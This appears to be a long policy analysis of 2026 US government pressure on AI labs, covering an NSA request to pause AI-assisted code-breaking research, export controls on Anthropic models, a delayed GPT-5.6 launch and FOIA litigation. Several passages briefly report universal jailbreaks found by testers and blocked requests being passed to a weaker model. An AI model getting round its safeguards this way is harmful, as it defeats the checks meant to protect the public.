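*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI on their own initiative about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer.

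Reuters reported on 6 December that Google had paused too. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Times dated the request only to "recent weeks", so the NSA may have asked more than once. VandeHei was unsure whether every lab had complied.

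The NSA was also considering longer-lasting restrictions, and had shared its proposals with the companies:

- people in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results;
- commercial AI users would face limits on searching for weaknesses in encryption methods.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

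On 8 December the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A pause in one field of research would be compatible with the NSA's denial.

### Why a mathematical weakness matters

Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and home Wi-Fi, and helps to secure electricity grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but seem extremely hard to reverse without a secret key, though nobody has proved that reversing them is hard. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might overturn some of these assumptions of difficulty.

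A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is worse than an ordinary software flaw in two ways. A developer can usually fix a flaw in one program with a patch, but a mathematical weakness affects every product that uses the same method, and replacing the method everywhere can take years. Replacing it also doesn't protect old messages encrypted with it. The NSA warned in its 2 December announcement that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If a foreign agency recorded a diplomat's message in 2026 and learned to break the encryption in 2030, it could read the message even if the embassy had switched to a better method in 2027.

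The government's proposed remedy is post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and ONCD acknowledged in a joint statement that the labs' discoveries affect some systems in use, but found no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Officials have not identified the affected methods.

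### The joint statement of 5 December

Two days after the Times's report, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, rather than over several years.

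The statement did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. But the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards on internal models apply to the labs' own cryptographers, they could have much the same effect as a pause.

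Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interpreted the statement as resistance to restrictions on American labs. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and argued that testing gives defenders time. But in a podcast released the next day, Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees what. In June he had objected to officials choosing the customers for GPT-5.6. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the government has a much stronger claim over code-breaking than over product launches.

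It is also unclear how much research the pause covered. On 30 November Anthropic published separate AI-assisted work on the mathematics behind post-quantum methods. If Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, either the company had finished this work before the pause or the pause allowed it.

### What legal power stood behind the request

Officials have not publicly cited any legal authority for the request. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive systems. Neither role gives it a general power to order a private company to stop mathematical research. Other government powers might apply, but only in narrower situations.

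| Power | What it could do | Why it falls short of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or share it with foreign staff | They restrict transfers of knowledge, not research by Americans |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Keep an invention secret on national security grounds | It applies only if someone seeks a patent |
| Classification | Restrict access to national security information | It covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it |

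A lab that complied could still make itself easier to regulate. Export rules exempt published information and "fundamental research", but research qualifies as fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A lab that keeps its results secret at the NSA's request may therefore lose the exemption. Export controls already cover some code-breaking technology, so the lab might then need a licence to share the work with researchers of certain nationalities, even in its own California office.

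Classification could work in a similar way. Officials would find it hard to classify a theorem that a lab proved on its own, but easier if a dedicated team proved it under an NSA contract. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it. A clearance requirement would cause the same problem for the labs' many foreign experts.

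There are no reports that the NSA threatened the labs. But the agency decides which models fall under the June order, and Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic only months earlier, so the labs had reasons to cooperate even if nobody mentioned a penalty. They may also have agreed that the work was dangerous. If officials did threaten the labs, the request could also raise free-speech questions.

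### The case for a pause and the case against

VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. The labs are largely responsible for their own security. A mathematical method may be short enough for one person to memorise, and once it leaks, nobody can undo the leak.

The NSA's best argument is probably that finding further attacks on the older methods would do little for defenders, because the first discoveries were enough to justify replacing those methods. A stronger attack could, however, be very useful to a thief. By this reasoning, the labs should tell the government what they have found and pause the research until the replacement is well under way.

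*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026), accepts part of this and supports closer coordination between labs, security agencies and academics. Goldwasser considers careful disclosure essential because people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But Goldwasser argues that researchers can delay publishing a discovery without delaying the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave them with weaker grounds for trust. Nor can anyone assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the field.

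The disagreement depends partly on how quickly others could make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's delay from the pause at nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two-thirds of that lead. If a Chinese lab could match Anthropic's October work 90 days later, it would do so in January, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish protecting their own systems until the first half of 2027. In that case, a pause would do little to keep the discoveries from China. But the real gap could be much longer, because an attack might need far more computing power than a Chinese lab has available, and a general estimate for models may not hold for this kind of mathematics.

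The NSA's argument applies to attacks on older cryptographic methods that everyone should soon abandon. It is weaker for research on post-quantum methods, because the best time to find a flaw in them is before the world adopts them. A pause on research into the older methods would be easier to defend than a halt to all cryptography research, but the press reports don't make clear which one the NSA wanted.

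The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it saw every discovery first, it could exploit weaknesses before the public knew about them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that the government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but argued that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics. The NSA did issue a public warning in this case, and sooner than the labs expected, according to VandeHei. That counts against the suspicion that it only wanted to keep the discoveries for itself.

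Secrecy still had drawbacks for the public. Soghoian wrote that the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Others had to guess which systems were unsafe, and rushing to replace a system can itself take important services offline.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had faced a similar problem half a century earlier, when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography. Until then, governments had done most of the advanced work in private. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

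The first attempts at control went badly. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences and publications might violate arms-export rules. The NSA said that Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that October, Hellman presented papers for two students because a Stanford lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend. In 1978 the government issued an order under the Invention Secrecy Act covering a device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests. That year the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also advised that it would be unconstitutional to require private researchers to get approval under the arms-export rules before publishing cryptographic ideas.

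The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that unrestricted publication could harm national security, and sought to negotiate with the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included university leaders, academics from mathematics, computing and engineering societies, and the NSA's general counsel.

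Trust between researchers and the NSA was still poor. That summer the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a leading public-key system, that it would not fund part of his research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected, fearing that the NSA might control publication of the work.

The NSA had shown interest in legal limits on publication, but the group's report of February 1981 recommended a voluntary trial:

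1. The NSA would describe, as precisely as it could, the subjects that concerned it, and invite authors to send it their papers before publication.
2. It would review each paper promptly and explain any change or delay it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
3. If the author disagreed, an advisory committee of five people with security clearances could consider the dispute. The NSA's director would choose two of them. The president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the president of the National Academy of Sciences.
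4. Neither the author nor the publisher would have to follow the NSA's advice.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that even voluntary restraint would damage research and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Other members apparently saw a voluntary system as a way to avoid a compulsory one.

Some authors sent the NSA their papers, and the agency seems to have asked for changes to only a few. The practice then faded without a formal end. Authors who ignored it faced no penalty, and the field was growing quickly, with its own conferences and many researchers outside the United States. Businesses also increasingly needed encryption they could examine and trust.

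In 1989, Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agreement did not keep the work secret, because several people had copies. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

| | Voluntary review from 1981 | Request of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA wanted | To see papers before publication | A pause, with further work limited to a small team |
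| Who negotiated | The NSA, universities and academic societies | Officials and a few AI companies |
| Published terms | Yes | None |
| If the two sides disagreed | An advisory committee with a majority from outside the NSA's choosing | No known procedure |
| If a researcher refused | No penalty | Unknown |

The 1981 system let researchers finish their work and then decide whether to publish it, which is close to the distinction Goldwasser draws. The 2026 request went further because it could prevent the discovery itself.

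The request may also be easier to enforce informally. The NSA of the 1980s had to persuade many independent academics, whereas a few companies now control the most capable American models and need the government's goodwill for their next releases. Foreign researchers are outside any such agreement, as they were in the 1980s. Soghoian raised this objection to the new proposals, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

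## What the cases share, and how far a developer can predict them

Officials had very different amounts of power over the companies in the seven cases. The tables below compare what officials asked for, what leverage they had, and the outcome.

| Case | Who asked | Demand | Leverage | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, from 2024 | Commerce's testing centre, now CAISI | Early access to new models | No formal power | Agreements without legal force |
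| Nvidia and AMD, 2025 | Trump | 15% of revenue from certain chip sales to China | Control of export licences | Export licences; no known instrument for the payment |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2025–26 | Pentagon | Permission for all lawful uses of Claude | Loss of federal and contractor business | Contract talks, then a designation under two statutes |
| Executive order, June 2026 | White House | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | None in the order | Executive order and voluntary framework |
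| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce and other officials | Repair or withdraw Fable 5 | Criminal and civil penalties | Is-informed letter |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Two White House offices | A first release to approved customers only | None stated | Request |
| Cryptography, autumn 2026 | NSA | A pause in research | None stated | Request |

| Case | What the companies gave | Duration | Public text | Outcome |
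|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Models, often with weaker safeguards | Since August 2024 | Summaries only | Still running, with five labs |
| Nvidia and AMD | A promise to share revenue | About four months from licence requirement to licences | None for the 15% | A general rule and a 25% tariff for stronger chips |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | All but two of Anthropic's restrictions | One designation in force since March 2026 | Court records | Conflicting rulings; rehearing request |
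| Executive order | Comments on a draft; participation is secret | Since June 2026 | The order, but not the framework | Still running |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A new classifier and promises about future models | 18 days | Terms of the letters; Anthropic's list of promises | Commerce lifted the controls |
| GPT-5.6 | A preview for about 20 organisations, and changes to the models | 13 days | Company statements | Public release |
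| Cryptography | Restricted access to findings; reported pauses at two labs | Since about October at Anthropic | Public statements, no terms | Unresolved in December 2026 |

### The common sequence

The chip deal, the letter to Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 followed much the same course. Officials became concerned about something specific, such as a Chinese supercomputer or a jailbreak. They talked to the company privately and made a demand while holding some other power over the company. The company made a concession, and officials then let it ship the chips or release the model.

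The remaining cases fit the pattern only in part. The testing agreements did not start with a concern about one model. In the June order, the White House responded to a concern about Mythos Preview with an invitation to the whole industry. The Pentagon never got the concession it wanted, and the outcome of the cryptography request is unknown.

When officials used a formal power, they often wanted something it was not designed to obtain. Export licensing exists to keep technology away from adversaries, but officials used it to get a share of revenue. The supply chain statutes protect government systems from sabotage, but Hegseth invoked them after failing to get a contract clause. Commerce imposed a licence requirement for foreigners on Anthropic and obtained promises about models that did not yet exist, as well as a classifier that also affects Americans. A developer can therefore learn something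 from the statutes about what officials may threaten, but much less about what they will ask for.

The cases differ most in whether the government made its demand through a legal order, a contract or only a request. Ignoring an order is a violation, which is why Anthropic pulled both models the same evening. A supplier that refuses a contract term should lose only that customer's business, though Anthropic found that it could lose more. A company that receives only a request has to guess what will happen if it refuses. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

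The government's choice of instrument had surprisingly little effect on how long the two models were delayed. It mattered more afterwards, because only Anthropic has a letter threatening renewed controls.

### Did officials treat like cases alike?

Fable 5 went offline after it found software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from finding. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but Commerce placed no such control on that model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if the government treats like cases alike, an administration worried about advanced cyber capabilities should have sent letters to other labs too.

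Even more oddly, Commerce left Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 online, although Anthropic listed it among the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration of an attack. Since the repair, Fable 5 has passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so someone who tries the method in Amazon's report may now get an answer from a weaker model that can do the same thing. Preventing those particular answers was probably not the officials' main aim.

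Officials may have worried about what other capabilities Fable 5's safeguards were blocking. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, too great a cyber risk for public release. On this view, Fable 5 was not comparable to the weaker GPT-5.5, even if the two gave identical answers to Amazon's prompts.

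But GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer to Fable 5 in capability, and British testers had found universal jailbreaks in it. Timing explains part of the milder treatment, because Fable 5 was already public, but it doesn't show what level of safeguards would have been enough for either company.

Officials also distinguished Anthropic by its conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported a senior official's view that the company's reaction to the concerns had led to the controls and damaged the government's trust. Regulators are commonly easier on companies that cooperate, but this makes a company's attitude during a few phone calls part of the standard, and the two sides disagree about what happened on those calls.

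The comparison with GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker than it first appears, and the one with GPT-5.6 is more troubling. Together they suggest that a lab could not have used one case to predict how officials would handle the next.

Nvidia and AMD were treated more equally, because both got the same 15% rate. A percentage is also much easier to apply equally than a judgment about whether a safeguard is strong enough.

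### Could a developer have known the standard?

The Cato Institute proposed judging the June letter by whether Anthropic could know the rules, whether it could adjust its behaviour to them in advance, and whether officials had clear authority to act. That authority was at best uncertain. On advance notice, Cato wrote that "no one saw this coming", but acknowledged that some scholars had warned that officials might use export controls this way.

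Anthropic could reasonably have expected officials to worry about a public model with the abilities of Mythos 5. It had withheld an earlier version for the same reason. It had also told the government a great deal. Anthropic says that by 30 June it had spent ten weeks working with the White House cyber office, the Treasury, Commerce and others on the approach behind the June order. That work must have started around 21 April, more than seven weeks before the letter. In its first statement after the shutdown, the company said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

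Anthropic could not tell from any of this how strong the safeguards had to be. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) asked which risks justify intervention and how much imperfection is acceptable. He argued that no lab can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a system that assumes perfect control may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

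OpenAI had more warning because it had seen what happened to Fable 5, but the extent of the restrictions still surprised it. According to Axios, the company said when the preview began that the government supported a broader launch "barring any concerns" from further testing. That condition left open what would count as a concern.

Some labs were apparently afraid to ask officials what they wanted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, described industry representatives as wary of pressing the White House for answers in case they provoked export controls. One policy adviser who works with major labs compared the situation to "walking on eggshells". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wanted a formal process to replace one-off licences.

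The same article quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" and saying that the administration's actions had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases. His criticism of the approvals has held up better than his claim about a moratorium, since officials had restricted models from only two companies, and both had made them generally available within two weeks of the article.

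Labs that have taken part in the framework since August may know more about the standard, but a start-up outside the briefings still knows roughly as little as Anthropic did in June.

### Whether one bargain binds the next

The bargains have limited the companies more than the officials. Trump raised the government's cut from 15% for the H20 to 25% for the H200 within four months. Commerce renegotiated its first testing agreements, and two years of cooperation under them did not protect Anthropic from the June letter. Anthropic made promises about future releases, but Commerce made none about how it would treat them.

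Staff turnover adds to the problem. In mid-June, after David Sacks had left, Axios reported that fellow White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and the head of policy at the White House cyber office were planning to leave too. CAISI's director, who was holding technical meetings that month, later resigned. An informal understanding with any of them would have meant little by autumn unless a successor chose to honour it. Axios also observed that without clear rules, companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

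A developer can still predict some of the government's demands from past bargains. After June, any lab with a model as good at hacking as Mythos could expect questions before launch, and the head of BIS had pointed out that Commerce has tools for limiting access. But a lab can't assume that each demand will be tougher than the last. The government's price for chip exports went up, while the maximum review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it.

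Settling these disputes also makes the next one harder to predict, because each settlement leaves the law as unclear as before for the next company. Still, the law firm HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's experience that working with regulators may bring faster and better results than suing them, and for a single company this is probably good advice. Anthropic got its models back online in 18 days by negotiating, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were still going after nine months.

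HSF Kramer also warned that letters to individual companies make export requirements more volatile and open to sudden reversals. Companies that only use AI are also affected, because a requirement can change before their suppliers have time to tell them.

### A launch planned for 60 days from now

Suppose a lab wants to release a model to the public in 60 days. It expects the NSA to classify the model as a covered frontier model and decides to take part in the voluntary review. To be cautious, it allows the full 30 days for government access, then 13 days for a partners' stage, the same length as the GPT-5.6 preview.

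If we count back from day 60, the lab has to give its partners the model on day 47 and the government on day 17, so it has 17 days to get the model close to its final form. The table compares this plan with two ways it could go wrong.

| | Model ready on day 17 | Model ready on day 30 | Ready on day 17, but a letter arrives after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government gets access | Day 17 | Day 30 | Day 17 |
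| Trusted partners get access | Day 47 | Day 60 | Day 47 |
| Public launch | Day 60 | Day 73 | Day 60 |
| Model goes offline | No | No | Day 63 |
| Model returns | – | – | Day 82 |

The last column uses the timing of Fable 5. Commerce's letter came three days after the launch, the controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access a day after they ended.

The lab can promise very few of these dates:

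- It can commit to giving the government access on day 17, because that depends mainly on its own engineers.
- It can tell customers that the model will not be public before day 60.
- It can probably promise that an older model will stay available as a substitute, as Anthropic's other models did in June.
- It can't promise a particular customer access on day 47, because officials help choose the partners.
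- It can't promise a public launch on day 60, or uninterrupted service after that. This is especially risky for customers abroad or with foreign staff.

A sales team could still honestly offer a conditional date, such as access within a week of the end of the review. That would be much less useful to a hospital or bank planning to switch systems on a particular weekend.

The plan may also be too optimistic. The 13-day and 18-day figures each come from a single case, and neither is a legal maximum. The order sets a limit of 30 days, but officials have not said publicly whether they can extend it. But there seem to be no reports of another shutdown like Fable 5's since June, so most launches will probably avoid the outcome in the last column, though it remains a risk to prepare for.

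### What the uncertainty has cost

#### Customers

The shutdown of Fable 5 affected customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to disable or reroute software connections to the restricted models and to record when access stopped and what they used instead. Businesses also had to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model without their knowledge. A company that had never bought Fable 5 directly might still have had foreign employees using it through a sales platform or coding tool.

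Reddie suggested that Anthropic's turning the models off for Americans too may also have served a political purpose, presumably by making the disruption the controls caused more visible. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data, it might be able to keep serving Americans after another such letter. Users would give up some privacy, and foreign customers would still lose access.

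#### Allies and foreign companies

The June letter made no exception for allies. Its literal wording covered the British government's testers, who had examined Fable 5 before its release. The partial reprieve on 26 June left out foreign organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for the international partners in Project Glasswing.

These events were in tension with the administration's export policy. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to help American companies sell packages of AI infrastructure, tools and models abroad, with faster licensing and priority access to federal credit. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Axios that the government's willingness to block all foreign use of the best models showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers.

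Reducing dependence on American technology companies was a prominent theme when the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France that week. Axios noted that the leaders also knew they could not rely only on domestic AI. The shutdown may therefore do more to encourage foreign governments to build or buy a second option than to make them abandon American models. These reactions came in the first week and don't show how many foreign customers left.

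#### Investors

Investors quickly noticed the problem. Four days after the letter, Roytburg (2026) summed it up in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*: "The government can shut it down." Axios noted in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. It quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who thought the controls were "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if they proved more than temporary.

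Anthropic described the risk in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its public positions. It told investors that it might face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. It also listed the return of export controls and the White House's framework for new models as risks. Anthropic nevertheless expects to continue its political advocacy.

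An earlier version of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in early October, warned that Trump's ban and the Pentagon's designation could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The October filing added that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

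Anthropic's roughly 94 pages of risk warnings are limited evidence of actual harm, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. The warnings show that Anthropic considers another intervention plausible enough to disclose, but not how likely one is.

The forecasting company FutureSearch expected the shutdown to make a long delay to the share sale more likely, but it hardly changed its median date, which moved from 20 to 15 December 2026. It lowered the chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78% and moved the late end of its range from May 2027 to April 2028. Anthropic's public filing in October has since made the longest delays look less likely.

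### Would fixed rules have been more predictable?

Defenders of case-by-case decisions can reply that a published standard would soon have been out of date. Over three successive versions, OpenAI's models went from never completing the British institute's simulated attack on a corporate network to usually succeeding. At that pace, a threshold that only one model crossed in spring might have covered several companies' ordinary products by autumn, and officials would have had to keep revising it.

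Agencies can also abandon published rules. Four months after issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the rule. A developer that had planned around it would have gained little certainty from its publication.

The other reply is that the delays were short. Eighteen days is not long to check a model that might help people break into computer systems, and neither company seems to have lost its place in the market. But frontier models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra only 56 days after GPT-5.6 became public, and a 13-day delay is almost a quarter of that period.

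Only the two model releases had short delays. Nvidia waited about four months for its H20 licences, and one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic is still in force.

The first reply is stronger, but it applies mainly to technical thresholds. Rules about who decides, how long they have and what reasons they must give should last much longer, because they don't depend on what the latest model can do. For planning, a fixed delay can be better than a shorter but uncertain one. If the 30-day review and the 13-day partners' stage were guaranteed limits, the lab in the example could promise its customers day 60, even though those 43 days are longer than either delay in June.

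## Who can check the bargains: courts, Congress and the public

Even when a developer can't predict what officials will demand, judges, legislators and citizens can review the demand afterwards. To do that, they need to know what the officials did. Protect Democracy argued in its *Complaint* (2026) that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", and that Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen. The nonprofit's lawsuit is the most direct attempt so far to make those terms public.

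### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. On 7 August 2026, four days after a White House official confirmed that the framework under the June order was finished, Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the framework, and it asked the agencies to process the requests quickly. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold that makes a model "covered".

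ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. That explanation is plausible, since ONCD's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests, more than the 110 it processed in the quarter. Delays are also common across the government, where the backlog reached a record in the 2025 financial year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day limit for deciding whether to speed up the request, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to send it by another route.

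Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the federal district court in Washington to order the records' release by the end of the month. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that winning later would help much less, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Arthur Rothrock, the head of Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the June export controls, provided a supporting statement (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*).

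The science office then released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the U.S. chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. In September the two sides reached an agreement on the records, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority.

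On 30 October, twelve weeks after the request, ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite the September agreement. ONCD did supply an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised it:

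| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; another secrecy statute; internal advice and privilege |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authorities, 24 May | 7 | Internal advice and privilege |
| 28 communications to labs naming cleared trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; another secrecy statute; confidential business information |

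According to the index, officials sent labs a message about cleared partners every three days on average over twelve weeks. Nearly all were emails, but one was a letter from Commerce. It may be the letter of 26 June in which Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. If so, the government withheld in full a document whose main terms Axios had already published. A leak doesn't oblige an agency to release the original, but this one would make it harder to believe that no sentence of the letter could safely be made public.

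### Will the exemptions hold?

Courts can overrule an agency's decision to withhold information. Under the usual standard, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarised in an unrelated case, a judge considers the refusal afresh, reads the exemptions narrowly and expects the agency to justify itself. In national security cases, however, judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm.

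**Exemption 1** protects properly classified information. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone has requested it, but the 2009 executive order on classification requires a senior official to direct that decision for each document. If the framework was classified from the start, anyone who read it at the August briefings should have had a security clearance, unless the government showed companies only an unclassified summary. A judge could ask for evidence of when the framework was classified and who approved it. Semafor also reported that officials had told AI firms about plans for a public event to promote the framework, which suggests the officials thought at least its outline was safe to discuss.

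**Exemption 3** protects information that another statute requires agencies to keep secret. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields certain information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act seems a poor fit for a framework the government wrote itself. It might fit the labs' customer lists a little better if a court accepted that choosing who gets a model early is a defensive measure.

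**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information that an agency obtained from outside the government. ONCD has a decent argument for withholding the customers' names, because a rival could use a lab's customer list to poach customers and a hacker could use it to find organisations that hold an unusually powerful hacking tool. But the government itself decided which of the labs' proposed customers to clear, and FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the rest. With the customers' names blacked out, the messages could still show which labs received them and how many organisations each lab got approved.

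Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and privileged advice. It probably covers the May draft, an unsigned order with lawyers' comments. It is a weaker basis for withholding the framework, a finished policy that officials discussed with outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell, "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records." Hammond also said that the agencies have no executive privilege. That may go too far, because the privilege for presidential communications can cover advice that White House staff prepare for the president.

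A useful precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), in which a judge in the same Washington court ordered the government to release a presidential directive on foreign development because officials had distributed it widely as policy. That directive was not classified, however, so Protect Democracy's chances of getting the framework depend mostly on Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The group is more likely to get at least part of the framework than the customers' names or the legal advice.

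Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Even a complete win in court would not reveal everything the public might want to know, because FOIA covers only existing records. If an official makes a demand by phone and nobody writes it down, FOIA does not cover it.

### What members of Congress asked

Congress can get information that the public can't, including classified information. On 18 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two Democrats (Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu) and two Republicans (Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin) in the U.S. House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private. Some of the answers have since become public, though often from somebody other than Lutnick.

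| What the members asked | What has become public |
|---|---|
| Which legal provisions supported the letter? | Lutnick cited two in the letter itself |
| Did Commerce follow the interagency and public-notice process? | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that there was no interagency review |
| What evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, and who evaluated the models? | Kessler pointed to CAISI, which had paused its public reports |
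| Do other models have the same capability? | An official told Axios that none exceeded Mythos; Anthropic says weaker models reproduced Amazon's results |
| When did officials first raise the concern, and did they ask for a voluntary fix? | Sacks says they asked first; a person close to Anthropic says contact began the same day |
| What criteria would lead Commerce to lift the controls? | Lutnick cited a new evaluation and Anthropic's promises, but gave no general criteria |
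| Will other developers get similar letters, and will Commerce write a rule? | Kessler said only that BIS has "tools at our disposal" |

Kessler gave his answers at a House hearing in July. A hearing makes it harder for an official to ignore a question, and members can follow up on a vague reply. Kessler still did not explain how strong a model's safeguards must be, which is what other developers most needed to know.

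On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) sent a broader letter to six senior officials. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns and objected mainly to the process. Among their nine requests, they wanted to know:

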